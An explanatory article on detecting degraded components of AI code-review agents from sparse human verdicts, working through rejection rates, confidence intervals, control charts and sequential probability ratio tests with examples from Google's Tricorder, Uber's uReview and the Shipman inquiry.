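# Monitoring and retiring the components of AI agents from sparse human verdicts

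## The decision and the data behind it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, often using tools such as a code search or a test runner. Engineers usually assemble an agent from components, which are separable parts such as checkers, rules, skills and prompts. They can trace each output to the component that produced it. One component can fail while the others still work. For example, a new version of the underlying model can break a prompt that used to work, and a rule can remain in place after the convention it was based on has changed. Someone then has to decide whether to repair or remove the component, usually with little evidence. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running. Human judgements on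 a small share of the outputs are the nearest substitute.

Code review, the reading of a proposed change (a "pull request") before it joins a shared codebase, offers well-documented examples of agent components. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an agent that runs up to seven specialised reviewers on a change, each with its own prompt, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. These reviewers are one kind of component, and learned rules are another. Bugbot, the review tool of the software company Cursor, turns developers' reactions to past reviews into extra instructions for future ones. It has generated more than 44,000 of these rules, according to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*.

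*uReview* (Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes Uber's review agent, which has three assistants, for bugs, house conventions and security. The system logs every comment with the assistant that wrote it, the comment's category and any "Useful" or "Not Useful" rating from a developer. Without a record of which assistant wrote the comment, a bad rating would count against the whole agent and wouldn't show which part to fix.

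### From verdicts to a rate

A verdict is a person's judgement that one output was right or useful (accepted) or was not (rejected). Giving one can take very little effort. For example, the tool described in Anthropic's *Code Review* attaches a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button to every comment it posts. If people judge n outputs of a component and reject x of them, its rejection rate is x/n. A component's baseline is its rejection rate when it is working as intended. Baselines are rarely zero, so monitoring means looking for a rise above the baseline.

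The following sections apply each method to the same example, a code-review agent with twelve checkers. Each checker reports about 200 findings a week, and people give verdicts on 20 of them. They reject 10% of a healthy checker's findings and 25% of a degraded one's. The example is invented, but its proportions are realistic. *Building uReview* (Bond and Ketkar, 2026) reports around 25,000 comments a week at Uber, about 10% of which get feedback. Cloudflare's least active reviewer, which looks at software releases, produced 745 findings in a month. If 10% of those got feedback, as at Uber, it would collect about 17 verdicts a week.

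Suppose that the code passing one healthy checker in a week contains 300 real problems of the kind it looks for.

| | Real problem | No real problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 180 (true reports) | 20 (false reports) |
| Not reported | 120 (misses) | – |

Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Recall is the share of all real problems that the checker reports, here 180 out of 300, or 60%. Verdicts cover only the top row, because people can judge only the comments they see. A checker can therefore have a very low rejection rate and still find few of the problems. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, on 174 pull requests that each contained a known defect. AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems in the test caught about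 a third.

Even for the top row, the rejection rate equals one minus precision only if the verdicts are accurate and cover a fair sample of the reports, and neither condition holds reliably. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers 332,693 comments that the review tool CodeRabbit posted in 239 open-source projects. Developers replied to 31,073 of them, about 9%. The researchers sorted a sample of the replies by hand and had a language model sort the rest. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they answered, but 42% of those rejections concerned valid suggestions that clashed with a deliberate design choice or a personal preference. Invalid suggestions made up only about 33% of the answered comments. Calculating precision from the rejection rate alone would give 44%, but if the accepted and discussed comments were all sound, precision was about 67%.

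Zhao makes a similar unsupported inference in the other direction, from what developers did to whether the bug reports were correct. When Bugbot left beta, developers had resolved 52% of the bugs it reported by the time they merged the code, and Zhao takes this to mean that the rest were false positives. Some probably were, but others may have been real bugs that developers chose not to fix.

The fair-sample condition can fail just as badly. If developers respond to one in four of the false reports from the healthy checker in the table, because false reports annoy them, but to only one in twelve of its true reports, they give 5 rejections and 15 acceptances. The rejection rate is then 25%, the same as a degraded checker's, although precision is still 90%. A constant bias does limited harm to monitoring because it also raises the baseline, so a rise above the baseline is still informative.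 A change in how people give verdicts does more harm, because it can move the rejection rate when the checker has not changed.

A rejection rate should count only findings that received a verdict, since silence may mean agreement, indifference or a comment nobody read. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers at the company mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That is a share of all findings, and the announcement does not give the number that were rated. If engineers had rated one finding in ten, the rejection rate among rated findings could be nearly 10%.

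### How little twenty verdicts can settle

Leave those problems aside and assume accurate, independent verdicts on a random sample. Chance alone still moves the rate a good deal. If a checker's true rejection rate is p, the number of rejections among n verdicts follows the binomial distribution, the same law that governs the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The typical chance error in the observed rate, its standard error, is

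√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.10 and n = 20, this comes to √(0.0045), or 0.067. A healthy checker's weekly rate typically differs from its true 10% by 6.7 percentage points, nearly half of the 15-point gap that the monitor has to detect. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many verdicts. Estimating a 10% rate to within 3 points either way, at the usual 95% confidence, takes about 385 verdicts, or 19 weeks of data.

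The textbook 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. For 2 rejections in 20, that gives −3% to 23%, but a rejection rate can't be negative. A week with no rejections gives a standard error of zero and a range of no width, even though 20 acceptances don't prove the checker is perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such ranges on tens of thousands of simulated datasets with known true rates and found that they were generally too narrow on small samples. Even with 100 data points, a nominal 95% range contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

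An exact interval works from the binomial distribution itself. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the procedure. For 2 rejections in 20 and 95% confidence, it goes as follows:

- The upper limit is the true rate at which 2 or fewer rejections would turn up only 2.5% of the time. That rate is 31.7%.
- The lower limit is the true rate at which 2 or more rejections would turn up only 2.5% of the time. That rate is 1.2%.

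A checker with 2 rejections in 20 verdicts matches the healthy rate of 10%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 31.7%, a range that includes the degraded rate of 25%. With 5 rejections in 20, the interval runs from 8.7% to 49.1%, which includes the healthy rate. In these two ordinary cases, one week of verdicts alone cannot rule out either state.

Exact intervals tend to be too wide. Bowyer and colleagues prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well on small samples and gives 2.8% to 30.1% here. The choice hardly affects the decision, because the exact and Wilson intervals both include 10% and 25%.

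All of these ranges assume that verdicts are independent, but real verdicts often come in groups. When one developer rejects five comments on the same pull request, the evidence is closer to one verdict than to five. A team whose 20 verdicts come from four pull requests therefore has more uncertainty than these ranges show. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped data and found that, on small samples, the textbook intervals had the wrong coverage even after the standard correction for grouping.

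### Four actions and two costs

Whoever maintains the checkers can *keep*, *repair*, *suppress* or *retire* each one. Keeping a checker means leaving it unchanged, and repairing it means changing its prompt, rule or model. Bond and Ketkar explain that the teams that write review rules at Uber see how developers respond to them, so an author who learns that colleagues dislike a rule can rewrite it. Suppressing a checker means hiding its outputs from users, though it may still run. Uber's system, for example, holds back comments from categories that developers have found of little value. Retiring a checker means removing it from use.

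Repairing, suppressing and retiring a checker affect the evidence about it differently. A repaired checker is in effect a new one, and verdicts on the old version are weak evidence about it, so the count starts again near zero. Suppressing a checker hides its findings, so the team no longer gets verdicts on them in the ordinary way, though it can still ask someone to judge a sample. A retired checker produces no findings to judge, so no later verdict can show that retiring it was a mistake.

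Deciding whether to retire a component means weighing the risk of losing a good one against the risk of keeping a bad one. In the running example, retiring a healthy checker forfeits 180 true reports a week, while keeping a degraded one raises the number of false reports developers see each week from 20 to 50. On those counts alone, retiring even a degraded checker looks unwise, because it is still right three times in four and, at the same volume, delivers 150 true reports a week. But the counts omit how false reports affect the rest of the agent. Choudhary and colleagues observe that engineers who meet many false positives start to ignore the tool's comments, which would make the other eleven checkers less useful too. The right choice depends on how serious a missed problem would be, so a team might sensibly accept more false reports from a security checker than from one that checks variable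 names.

Any rule for acting on verdicts can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm is a signal that a component has degraded when it has not. Detection delay is the number of verdicts, or the time, between a real degradation and the signal. For example, a crude rule might signal whenever a checker collects 5 or more rejections in a week. A healthy checker does so in 4.3% of weeks, or about once in 23 weeks. This mean time to a signal is the rule's average run length at the healthy rate. Across all twelve checkers, the rule produces a false alarm about every other week. A degraded checker trips the rule in 59% of weeks, so the signal takes 1.7 weeks on average, or 34 verdicts.

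If eleven checkers are healthy and one is degraded, an average week produces 0.59 true signals and 0.48 false ones. A team that retired every checker on its first signal would be wrong almost half the time. A signal from a rule like this justifies a closer look and perhaps suppression in the meantime.

Raising the cut-off to 6 rejections reduces false alarms to about one every seven weeks across all twelve checkers, but increases the average delay to 2.6 weeks. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of methods for spotting a change as data arrive, calls this trade-off between false alarms and delay a fundamental problem of the field. Some methods limit the probability of a false alarm instead of lengthening the average time before one, and according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), this often adds further delay.

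A better method can get more out of the same verdicts, many of which the weekly cut-off wastes. A checker with 4 rejections every week for four weeks never reaches a cut-off of 5, although a healthy checker would collect 16 or more rejections in 80 verdicts only about one time in 190. A control chart plots the rejection rate over time against limits that a stable checker seldom crosses, to separate ordinary week-to-week scatter from a change worth investigating. A sequential test compares the evidence for the 10% and 25% rates after every verdict and stops as soon as it favours one of them strongly enough. A hierarchical model estimates the rates of all twelve checkers together, so the estimate for a checker with few verdicts also uses data from the rest.

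## Google's Tricorder: percentage limits and control charts

Google's engineers faced the same decision before language models reviewed code. In July 2013 they launched Tricorder, which runs static analysers on every proposed change and posts their findings as comments in code review. A static analyser is a program that looks for problems in source code without executing it. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes about 30 analysers, from style checkers to tools that recognise common bug patterns, which together produced about 93,000 findings on an average day. Two or three people maintained the platform, and teams across the company wrote most of the analysers, so the maintainers needed an easy way to see which ones had gone wrong.

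The Tricorder team used developers' clicks as feedback. Developers could click "Not useful" on any finding. A reviewer could also click "Please fix" to ask whoever wrote the change to deal with the problem, and that person could click "Apply fix" to accept an automatic correction. On an average day, developers clicked "Please fix" 716 times and "Not useful" 48 times, which together is less than 1% of the number of findings. The response rate was probably higher among findings that people saw, because most findings were on unchanged lines, and the review tool hides those findings by default.

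If N, P and A are the numbers of "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix" clicks on an analyser's comments, then

not-useful rate = N / (N + P + A).

This is a rejection rate that treats clicks as verdicts. The daily averages give a rate of 48/764, or 6.3%, excluding any "Apply fix" clicks, which would lower the rate. The weekly rate for the whole platform was typically around 5% in the later part of 2014, and the most successful analysers had rates between 0 and 3%.

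The not-useful rate is biased in both directions. Developers often fixed a problem before a reviewer saw it, or in their own editor, without leaving a click, which makes the rate too high. They also ignored many comments they disliked, which makes it too low. Sadowski and colleagues still found clicks a good signal of annoyance, which they most wanted to know about. They count any report that a developer chooses not to act on as an "effective false positive", even if it is technically correct. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, point out that the alternative of counting a rule's findings rewards noisy rules, and they don't consider the share of findings that developers fix ideal either.

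### The limits in practice

Google set two limits on the rate. An analyser at 10% or more went on probation, and its author had to show progress. The maintainers could immediately turn off an analyser above 25%, but they usually worked with its author instead. They worried less about a temporary rise in an analyser that few developers saw. Sadowski and colleagues thought the policy was valuable mainly because it made expectations clear to analyser authors.

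DocComments, for example, is an analyser that looks for errors in Java documentation comments. It began on probation, and its developer brought the rate below 10%. In week 24 of 2014 someone introduced a bug into the analyser, and "Not useful" clicks rose sharply. Anyone who clicked was offered a link for filing a bug report, already filled in with the details of the analyser's comment. Between 10% and 60% of clicks led to a report, depending on the analyser. The developer of DocComments used these reports and the click logs to find the bug, and released a fix in week 33.

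Nine weeks is a long time for a fault that showed up in the clicks at once. Sadowski and colleagues don't say how much of that time went on noticing the problem and how much on diagnosing and repairing it. A better monitoring rule can shorten only the time it takes to notice a problem. The bug reports helped with diagnosis and repair, because a rate that shows something is wrong doesn't identify the fault.

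By January 2018 the platform had 146 analysers. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the stated policy had become stricter, and the team disabled an analyser above 10% until its author improved it. Permanent removal was rare. Several times the team disabled an analyser only while its author removed or revised the noisiest sub-checks. According to a footnote, one of the paper's authors originally chose the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to suit developers and matched the cut-off at other companies.

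The team fixed some checks without changing their analysis. One check warned about extra arguments to a text-formatting function, and about once a week a developer reported that the warning was wrong. Every reported warning was correct, so retiring the check because of these verdicts would have removed a check that worked. The developers had misunderstood which placeholders the function accepted, and the reports stopped when the team reworded the message.

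In a later book chapter, Google puts the overall rate of effective false positives just below 5% and describes disabling an HTML checker that was wrong so often that developers routinely hid its results. The personal settings they used to hide results had also concealed other faults. For example, a C++ checker was running on Objective-C files, and the maintainers found out only after they removed the settings and complaints arrived. When users can mute a component individually, the people most annoyed by it stop giving verdicts.

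### What a fixed percentage does with few verdicts

A limit of 10% looks equally strict for every analyser. In fact its strictness depends on how many verdicts the analyser gets. Take one whose true rejection rate is 5%, comfortably inside the limit. With 20 verdicts a week, two rejections are enough to reach 10%, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of two or more:

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.264.

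This acceptable analyser would reach the probation limit in about 26% of weeks. The same calculation for other volumes gives very different answers.

| Verdicts in a week | Rejections that reach 10% | Share of weeks in which a true rate of 5% reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 23% |
| 10 | 1 | 40% |
| 20 | 2 | 26% |
| 70 | 7 | 6% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% |

A bundle of style checks called Linter drew 416 of Tricorder's 716 daily "Please fix" clicks. The other analysers averaged about ten a day each, or roughly seventy a week, so Google's rule had more data to work with than the running example offers. The maintainers also looked into a bad week before acting on it, so a false alarm took some of their time but seldom led them to remove an analyser.

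Applied mechanically to the twelve code-review checkers, the limits do badly. A healthy checker has a true rate of 10%, so it would reach the probation limit in 61% of weeks. It reaches 25%, the earlier cut-off of 5 rejections in 20, in 4.3% of weeks. With twelve healthy checkers, the chance that at least one does so in a given week is

1 − (1 − 0.043)¹² = 0.41.

The 41% depends on the wording of the rule. If the policy requires a rate *above* 25%, a checker needs 6 rejections, and the figure falls to 13%.

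A more basic difficulty is that a fixed percentage limit tests whether a component is good enough, while a monitor has to detect whether it has changed. If the rejection rate of an analyser with plenty of verdicts rises from 2% to 8%, something has probably broken, yet the rate is still below the 10% limit. Manufacturing engineers separate these two tasks. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, stress that judging a product against its specification is different from monitoring whether the process is stable. A team needs to do both, since a checker can also be stable at an unacceptable rate.

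### Shewhart's chart for proportions

Control charts, which the statistician Walter Shewhart introduced in manufacturing, are used to detect change. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) reviews how to set them up and what tends to go wrong. The p-chart, the version for proportions, plots each week's rejection rate against limits that depend on the component's baseline and the number of verdicts.

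The limits follow from the binomial distribution. Score each verdict 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance. If the baseline is p₀, a single score has mean p₀ and variance p₀(1 − p₀). The variances of n independent scores add up, and dividing the total by n to get a rate divides its variance by n². The weekly rate therefore has mean p₀ and the standard error given earlier, √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). Shewhart placed the limits three standard errors either side of the mean:

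p₀ ± 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

For a healthy checker with p₀ = 0.10 and n = 20, the upper limit is 0.10 + 3 × 0.067 = 0.301. Six rejections, or 30%, is just below the limit, so the chart signals at seven rejections.

Setting the limits at three standard errors is a convention with two justifications. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees that a stable process falls outside these limits at most one time in nine. If the plotted values are normally distributed, this happens only about 0.27% of the time.

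The lower limit is −0.10. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that a negative limit is conventionally replaced with zero, so no week can fall below it. At this baseline, the lower limit is positive only with more than 81 verdicts a week. With 81 or fewer, the chart can't flag a fall in rejections, whether it comes from an improvement or from developers no longer bothering to complain.

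We can judge the upper limit by its average run length, the mean number of weeks until the first signal. If each week independently has probability q of a signal, the first signal arrives in week k with probability (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹q, so the mean is 1/q. A healthy checker gets 7 or more rejections in a week with probability 0.00239, so its average run length is about 419 weeks, or eight years. For a degraded checker, the probability is 0.214 and the average run length is 4.7 weeks.

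| Rejections in 20 that trigger a signal | Average run length, healthy | Average run length, degraded | Weeks with a false alarm among twelve healthy checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 41% |
| 6 | 89 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 13% |
| 7 (three-sigma limit) | 419 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 2.8% |
| 8 | 2,406 weeks | 9.8 weeks | 0.5% |

Individual checkers vary widely around these averages. A healthy checker has a 12% chance of a false alarm within its first year. Half of degraded checkers signal within three weeks, but 9% have not signaled after ten. Over the average delay of 4.7 weeks, a degraded checker gives developers about 140 more false reports than a healthy one would.

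A sudden, large rise in the rejection rate is much easier to catch. If a fault pushes the rate to 60%, the chart signals in the first week more than 99% of the time. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend Shewhart charts for large shifts like this and other methods for small and moderate ones.

Most researchers assume a healthy average run length of 200 or 370 samples, but the right value depends on how often samples arrive and how disruptive each alarm is. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that took 30 samples an hour, so 370 samples took only 12.3 hours. Standard charts would have stopped production far more often than the factory's own rules did. At one sample a week, 370 samples take about seven years. A team that only has to read a few comments after each alarm could reasonably accept more frequent false alarms to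 get earlier warnings.

### Exact limits for small counts

The three-sigma formula's false-alarm rate assumes a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when a healthy week averages only two rejections. Under a normal distribution, 0.135% of healthy weeks would exceed the upper limit, or one false alarm every 741 weeks. The binomial distribution gives one every 419 weeks, because rejection counts have a longer upper tail.

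Exact limits avoid the approximation. You choose the weekly false-alarm probability you can tolerate, and the limit is the smallest count that a healthy checker reaches with no more than that probability. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* tabulates such limits for samples of 5 to 50, with a maximum false-alarm probability of 0.003. For 20 verdicts and a 10% baseline, the exact limit is 7, the same as the three-sigma limit.

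With a 2% baseline and 20 verdicts a week, the three-sigma limit is 11.4%, so 3 rejections cross it, which happens by chance about once in 141 weeks. The exact method requires 4 rejections, which gives a false alarm about once in 1,670 weeks. No threshold gives a rate between these two, because rejections are whole numbers. Castagliola, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Synthetic Phase II Shewhart-type Attributes Control Charts When Process Parameters are Estimated*, note that for this reason three-sigma limits on counts don't give a constant average run length (here, the average number of weeks until a false alarm). A team monitoring components with different baselines should calculate the run length for each one.

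The limit also has to change with the number of verdicts. At the 10% baseline, it takes 4 rejections to trigger a signal in a week with 10 verdicts and 10 rejections in a week with 40.

Both methods assume independent verdicts. If developers judge comments two at a time and always give both the same verdict, twenty verdicts contain only ten independent ones, and a healthy checker crosses the limit of 7 about once every 78 weeks instead of once every 419. One remedy that Zwetsloot and colleagues discuss is to set the limits from the scatter observed between weeks, which works if that scatter contains only ordinary variation.

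### Combining evidence from several weeks

Pooling weeks is the simplest way to use some of the evidence that a weekly limit discards. Over two weeks a checker gets 40 verdicts, so the standard error falls to 4.7 points and the three-sigma limit falls from 30% to 24%. The average run length for a healthy checker hardly changes, at 395 weeks. The average delay in detecting a degradation falls from 4.7 weeks to 3.6 if the degradation begins at the start of a two-week block, and to about 4.1 if it begins halfway through.

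Pooling four weeks doesn't speed up detection any further. The limit drops to 20%, or 17 rejections in 80, and a degraded checker exceeds it in 82% of blocks, but nobody finds out until the block ends. The average delay is 4.9 weeks, slightly longer than with the weekly chart, although false alarms become rare, at about one in 1,900 weeks. Longer blocks also delay detection of a sudden collapse, which a weekly chart would catch at once. Zwetsloot and colleagues accept that combining data over time reduces noise, but warn against overdoing it.

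Run rules keep the weekly points and add signals for suspicious patterns. A common rule signals when two of three successive points lie more than two standard errors above the baseline. In the running example, that means 5 or more rejections in each of two weeks out of three. Adding this rule to the ordinary limit of 7 cuts the average delay from 4.7 weeks to 2.9. It also cuts the healthy average run length from 419 weeks to 185, so false alarms become more than twice as frequent. This is still a better trade-off than lowering the weekly limit to 6, which would shorten the delay by only another 0.3 weeks and double the frequency of false alarms again.

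Adding every rule the software offers makes false alarms more frequent. For normally distributed data, Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules* gives a rate of one false alarm in 370 points with the basic limit alone and one in about 92 with four rules together. At one point a week for each of twelve checkers, the four rules would produce a false alarm about every eight weeks. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* suggests the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart as a more sensitive alternative that does not need these extra rules.

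### When the baseline is itself an estimate

The examples so far used a known healthy rate of 10%. A real team has to estimate the rate from verdicts given during a period when it believes the checker was working properly. If the true rate is 10% and the team uses ten weeks of data, or 200 verdicts, the estimate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The number of rejections in those ten weeks, which is partly chance, sets the limit the team uses from then on.

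| Rejections in 200 baseline verdicts | Chance | Limit the team sets | Healthy average run length | Degraded average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or fewer | 9% | 5 or lower | 23 weeks or less | 1.7 weeks or less |
| 15 to 19 | 37% | 6 | 89 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 20 to 25 | 43% | 7 | 419 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| 26 or more | 10% | 8 or higher | 2,406 weeks or more | 9.8 weeks or more |

Fewer than half of such teams get the chart they intended. Estimating the baseline raises the chance of a false alarm in the first year from 12% to about 30%. The average run length over all possible baselines doesn't reveal this, because it also rises, from the intended 419 weeks to more than 500, as a few teams end up with charts that almost never signal.

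In this example, even 1,000 baseline verdicts are nearly as likely to produce a limit of 6 as a limit of 7, because the limit changes at an estimated baseline of about 9.9%, just below the true rate. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that a chart generally needs an impractically large baseline sample to perform as if the true rate were known. In *The np Chart with Guaranteed In-control Average Run Lengths*, Faraz, Heuchenne and Saniga adjust the limits instead of relying on a larger sample. They resample the baseline data many times to see how much the estimate could vary, then choose limits that keep the healthy average run length above a target with a specified probability. This usually slows detection, since protecting against an underestimated baseline requires a higher limit.

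Bad weeks in the baseline distort the limit more than chance does. If the checker was already degraded in four of the ten weeks, the average rate is 16%, the limit rises to 9 rejections, and a degraded checker takes 24 weeks on average to reach it. The standard procedure is therefore to review the baseline period first and remove the weeks that have an identified fault. For DocComments, that would mean leaving out the weeks between the bug and its fix. Removing weeks merely because they look high is a mistake, since it makes the baseline too low and false alarms more likely.

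Baselines also go out of date. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend checking regularly whether recent weeks without a signal still fit the baseline, and they suggest a rise in false alarms as one reason to do so. Someone who knows the component has to decide whether a shift is a fault to repair or a lasting change that the limits should reflect. This decision is often needed after an update to the underlying model.

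### Twelve charts at once

Even a good limit produces regular false alarms when a team applies it to many components. With the three-sigma limit, twelve healthy checkers together produce about one false alarm every 35 weeks, which is manageable. A platform with 146 similar healthy components would have one about every three weeks.

Whether that matters depends on how often components fail. Suppose each of the twelve checkers degrades once in two years on average, so one degrades about every nine weeks. About 80% of alarms are genuine with the limit at 7, but only about 18% are with the limit at 5, and a team that investigates every alarm at that lower limit will soon stop taking them seriously. A higher limit makes more sense the more reliable the components are.

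One response is to control the false-alarm rate for the whole group. Dividing the tolerated probability by twelve gives twelve checkers together the same weekly risk as a single chart, and leaves about 0.0002 for each. The lowest limit that satisfies this is 9 rejections, but the average delay in detecting a degraded checker then grows to 24 weeks, which is too long with so few verdicts.

Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, is less strict. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) cites earlier work that applies it to monitoring several processes at once. The standard procedure first computes each checker's p-value, the probability that a healthy checker would collect at least as many rejections. This is 0.0024 for 7 rejections and 0.0113 for 6. The procedure then ranks the twelve checkers from smallest p-value to largest, finds the largest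 k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/12 of the tolerated false discovery rate, and flags the first k checkers.

If the team tolerates a 10% share, the first threshold is 0.0083 and the second is 0.0167. A single checker with 6 rejections does not trigger an alarm, but two checkers with 6 rejections each in the same week both do, because two such results together are less likely to be chance. The procedure does not test whether alarms have a common cause. If five of the twelve checkers trigger alarms at once, the team should look for something they share, such as a new model version or a change in who gives the verdicts, before repairing any of them separately.

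## Bristol and Shipman: the sequential probability ratio test

A Shewhart chart judges each week separately, so it reacts slowly to a small but lasting rise in rejections. The sequential probability ratio test, used in wartime weapons factories, adds up the evidence case by case. Statisticians adapted it after two British medical scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an unusually high number of babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor arrested in 1998, murdered at least 215 patients. In *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, Spiegelhalter (2024) describes his statistical work for both public inquiries and says that proper monitoring could have picked out Shipman after about 40 deaths.

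The Shipman data came from death certificates. A 2001 review by Richard Baker compared the number that Shipman signed for patients who died at home or in the practice with the number expected from other local doctors' records. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) puts the excess by 1998 at 175 women and 49 men aged 65 or over. The inquiry investigated the deaths individually and reached similar numbers, with 189 women and 55 men over 65 counted as definite and probable victims (Spiegelhalter, 2019, *Learning from Data*).

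The method is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two candidate rates after each new piece of data. For Shipman, they were the expected death rate and double that rate. If deaths follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, then O deaths where E were expected are 2ᴼe⁻ᴱ times as probable under the doubled rate. The logarithm of this ratio is

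0.693 × O − E.

Each death adds 0.693 to the evidence, and each expected death subtracts 1. Spiegelhalter drew limits at 4.6, 9.2 and 13.8, for error probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Each probability applies both to falsely accusing a doctor and to missing a killer. Cutting the risk of error from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million therefore takes only three times as much evidence. Deaths among older women would have set off the alarm in 1985, thirteen years before Shipman's arrest.

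*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg, Kinsman and Treasure, 2003) dates the alarm for Shipman to either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. It also reports a test on deaths among children under one who had heart surgery at Bristol between 1984 and 1995, where an alarm was possible once the national register for 1991 had come out. Good comparison data were scarce. The Bristol Inquiry's statistical overview lists six sources on the hospital's results, and only two covered the whole country. One was a voluntary register that relied on surgeons' own figures, and the other was too unreliable to use for years before 1991.

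Nobody ran these tests at the time, and the one on Shipman would have been impossible because death rates for individual family doctors were not available. The statisticians who ran them later also knew what they were looking for. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, point out that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate when the decision to test comes after the bad results. A team that notices a bad week and then picks a test to confirm it has the same problem. The dates show how fast the method can be with good data and limits set in advance.

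### Why repeating an ordinary test causes false alarms

An ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Applied once at the 5% level, it gives a false alarm for at most 5% of healthy components. If a team repeats the test after every verdict, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

In the running example, suppose a team tests a healthy checker after every verdict and raises an alarm as soon as the result would have a probability below 5%. Two rejections in the first 3 verdicts are enough, as are 3 in the first 8, 4 in the first 14 or 5 in the first 20. A single test after 20 verdicts gives a false alarm 4.3% of the time, while testing after every verdict gives one 9.1% of the time in the first week alone.

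Repeating a significance test as results accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm, which becomes certain if the series never ends. Poloniecki and colleagues examined all 371 heart transplants at St George's Hospital in London between 1986 and 2000. They calculated that repeating a 5% test after each operation would produce a false alarm in 17% of such series, even if the true death rate stayed at the 15% benchmark.

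*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) found a larger effect when it compared several monitoring schemes on simulated data. One experiment generated 1,000 histories in which a model's true quality stayed at 90% while its measured quality fluctuated around that figure. Each scheme repeatedly compared the average of the latest 40 measurements with a baseline. An uncorrected 5% test raised a false alarm in about 80% of the histories, partly because of the repetition and partly because it treated the baseline as exact, although the baseline was also an average of 40 measurements. Because of this second error, even a single comparison would have raised a false alarm about one time in six. Two schemes based on cumulative sums, which take the whole monitoring period into account, raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of the histories.

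A team can divide the 5% among all the looks it plans to take, but it then needs an end date and a stricter threshold at each look. Heinrichs expects this approach to be more cautious than a method designed for sequential data.

### Wald's test for accept/reject verdicts

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the test that Spiegelhalter's team later applied to Shipman. For a component, the test compares a healthy rejection rate p₀ with a degraded rate p₁. A rejection is p₁/p₀ times as probable from a degraded component as from a healthy one, and an acceptance is (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) times as probable. If verdicts are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms can be added to a running total, with one fixed score for each rejection and another for each acceptance.

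With rates of 10% and 25%, the scores are:

- for a rejection, ln(0.25/0.10) = +0.916
- for an acceptance, ln(0.75/0.90) = −0.182

The total starts at zero. The team judges the checker degraded if the total reaches an upper limit B, and healthy if it falls to a lower limit A. Between the limits, the team waits for another verdict.

The limits follow from the errors that the team will tolerate. Let α be the probability of declaring a healthy checker degraded and β the probability of declaring a degraded one healthy. Lauritzen (2004), in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, derives the limits as follows. Take all the sequences of verdicts that end at the upper limit. Each is at least eᴮ times as probable from a degraded checker as from a healthy one, because that is the condition for stopping there. Adding up their probabilities keeps the inequality. For a degraded checker the sum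 is 1 − β, and for a healthy one it is α, so

1 − β ≥ eᴮα.

Treating this as an equality gives B = ln((1 − β)/α), and the same argument for the lower limit gives A = ln(β/(1 − α)). With both error rates at 5%, B = ln(19) = 2.944 and A = −2.944.

The equality would be exact if the total always landed on a limit. In practice it overshoots, because a single rejection moves it by 0.916. Lauritzen considers the discrepancy negligible in most cases. Here the overshoot lowers the false-alarm rate, since passing the upper limit means the evidence was stronger than required. The argument doesn't depend on how many verdicts the test takes, so a team can check the total after every verdict without increasing the error rate. The same property underlies testing by betting, a newer family of sequential methods.

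Four rejections in a row are enough to declare a checker degraded, since 4 × 0.916 = 3.665, while three give only 2.749. It takes 17 acceptances in a row to declare it healthy. Most sequences contain both rejections and acceptances, and the table shows the limits after a given number of verdicts, if the test has not already stopped.

| Verdicts so far | Rejections needed to declare it degraded | Rejections needed to declare it healthy |
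|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 or more | 0 |
| 40 | 10 or more | 3 or fewer |
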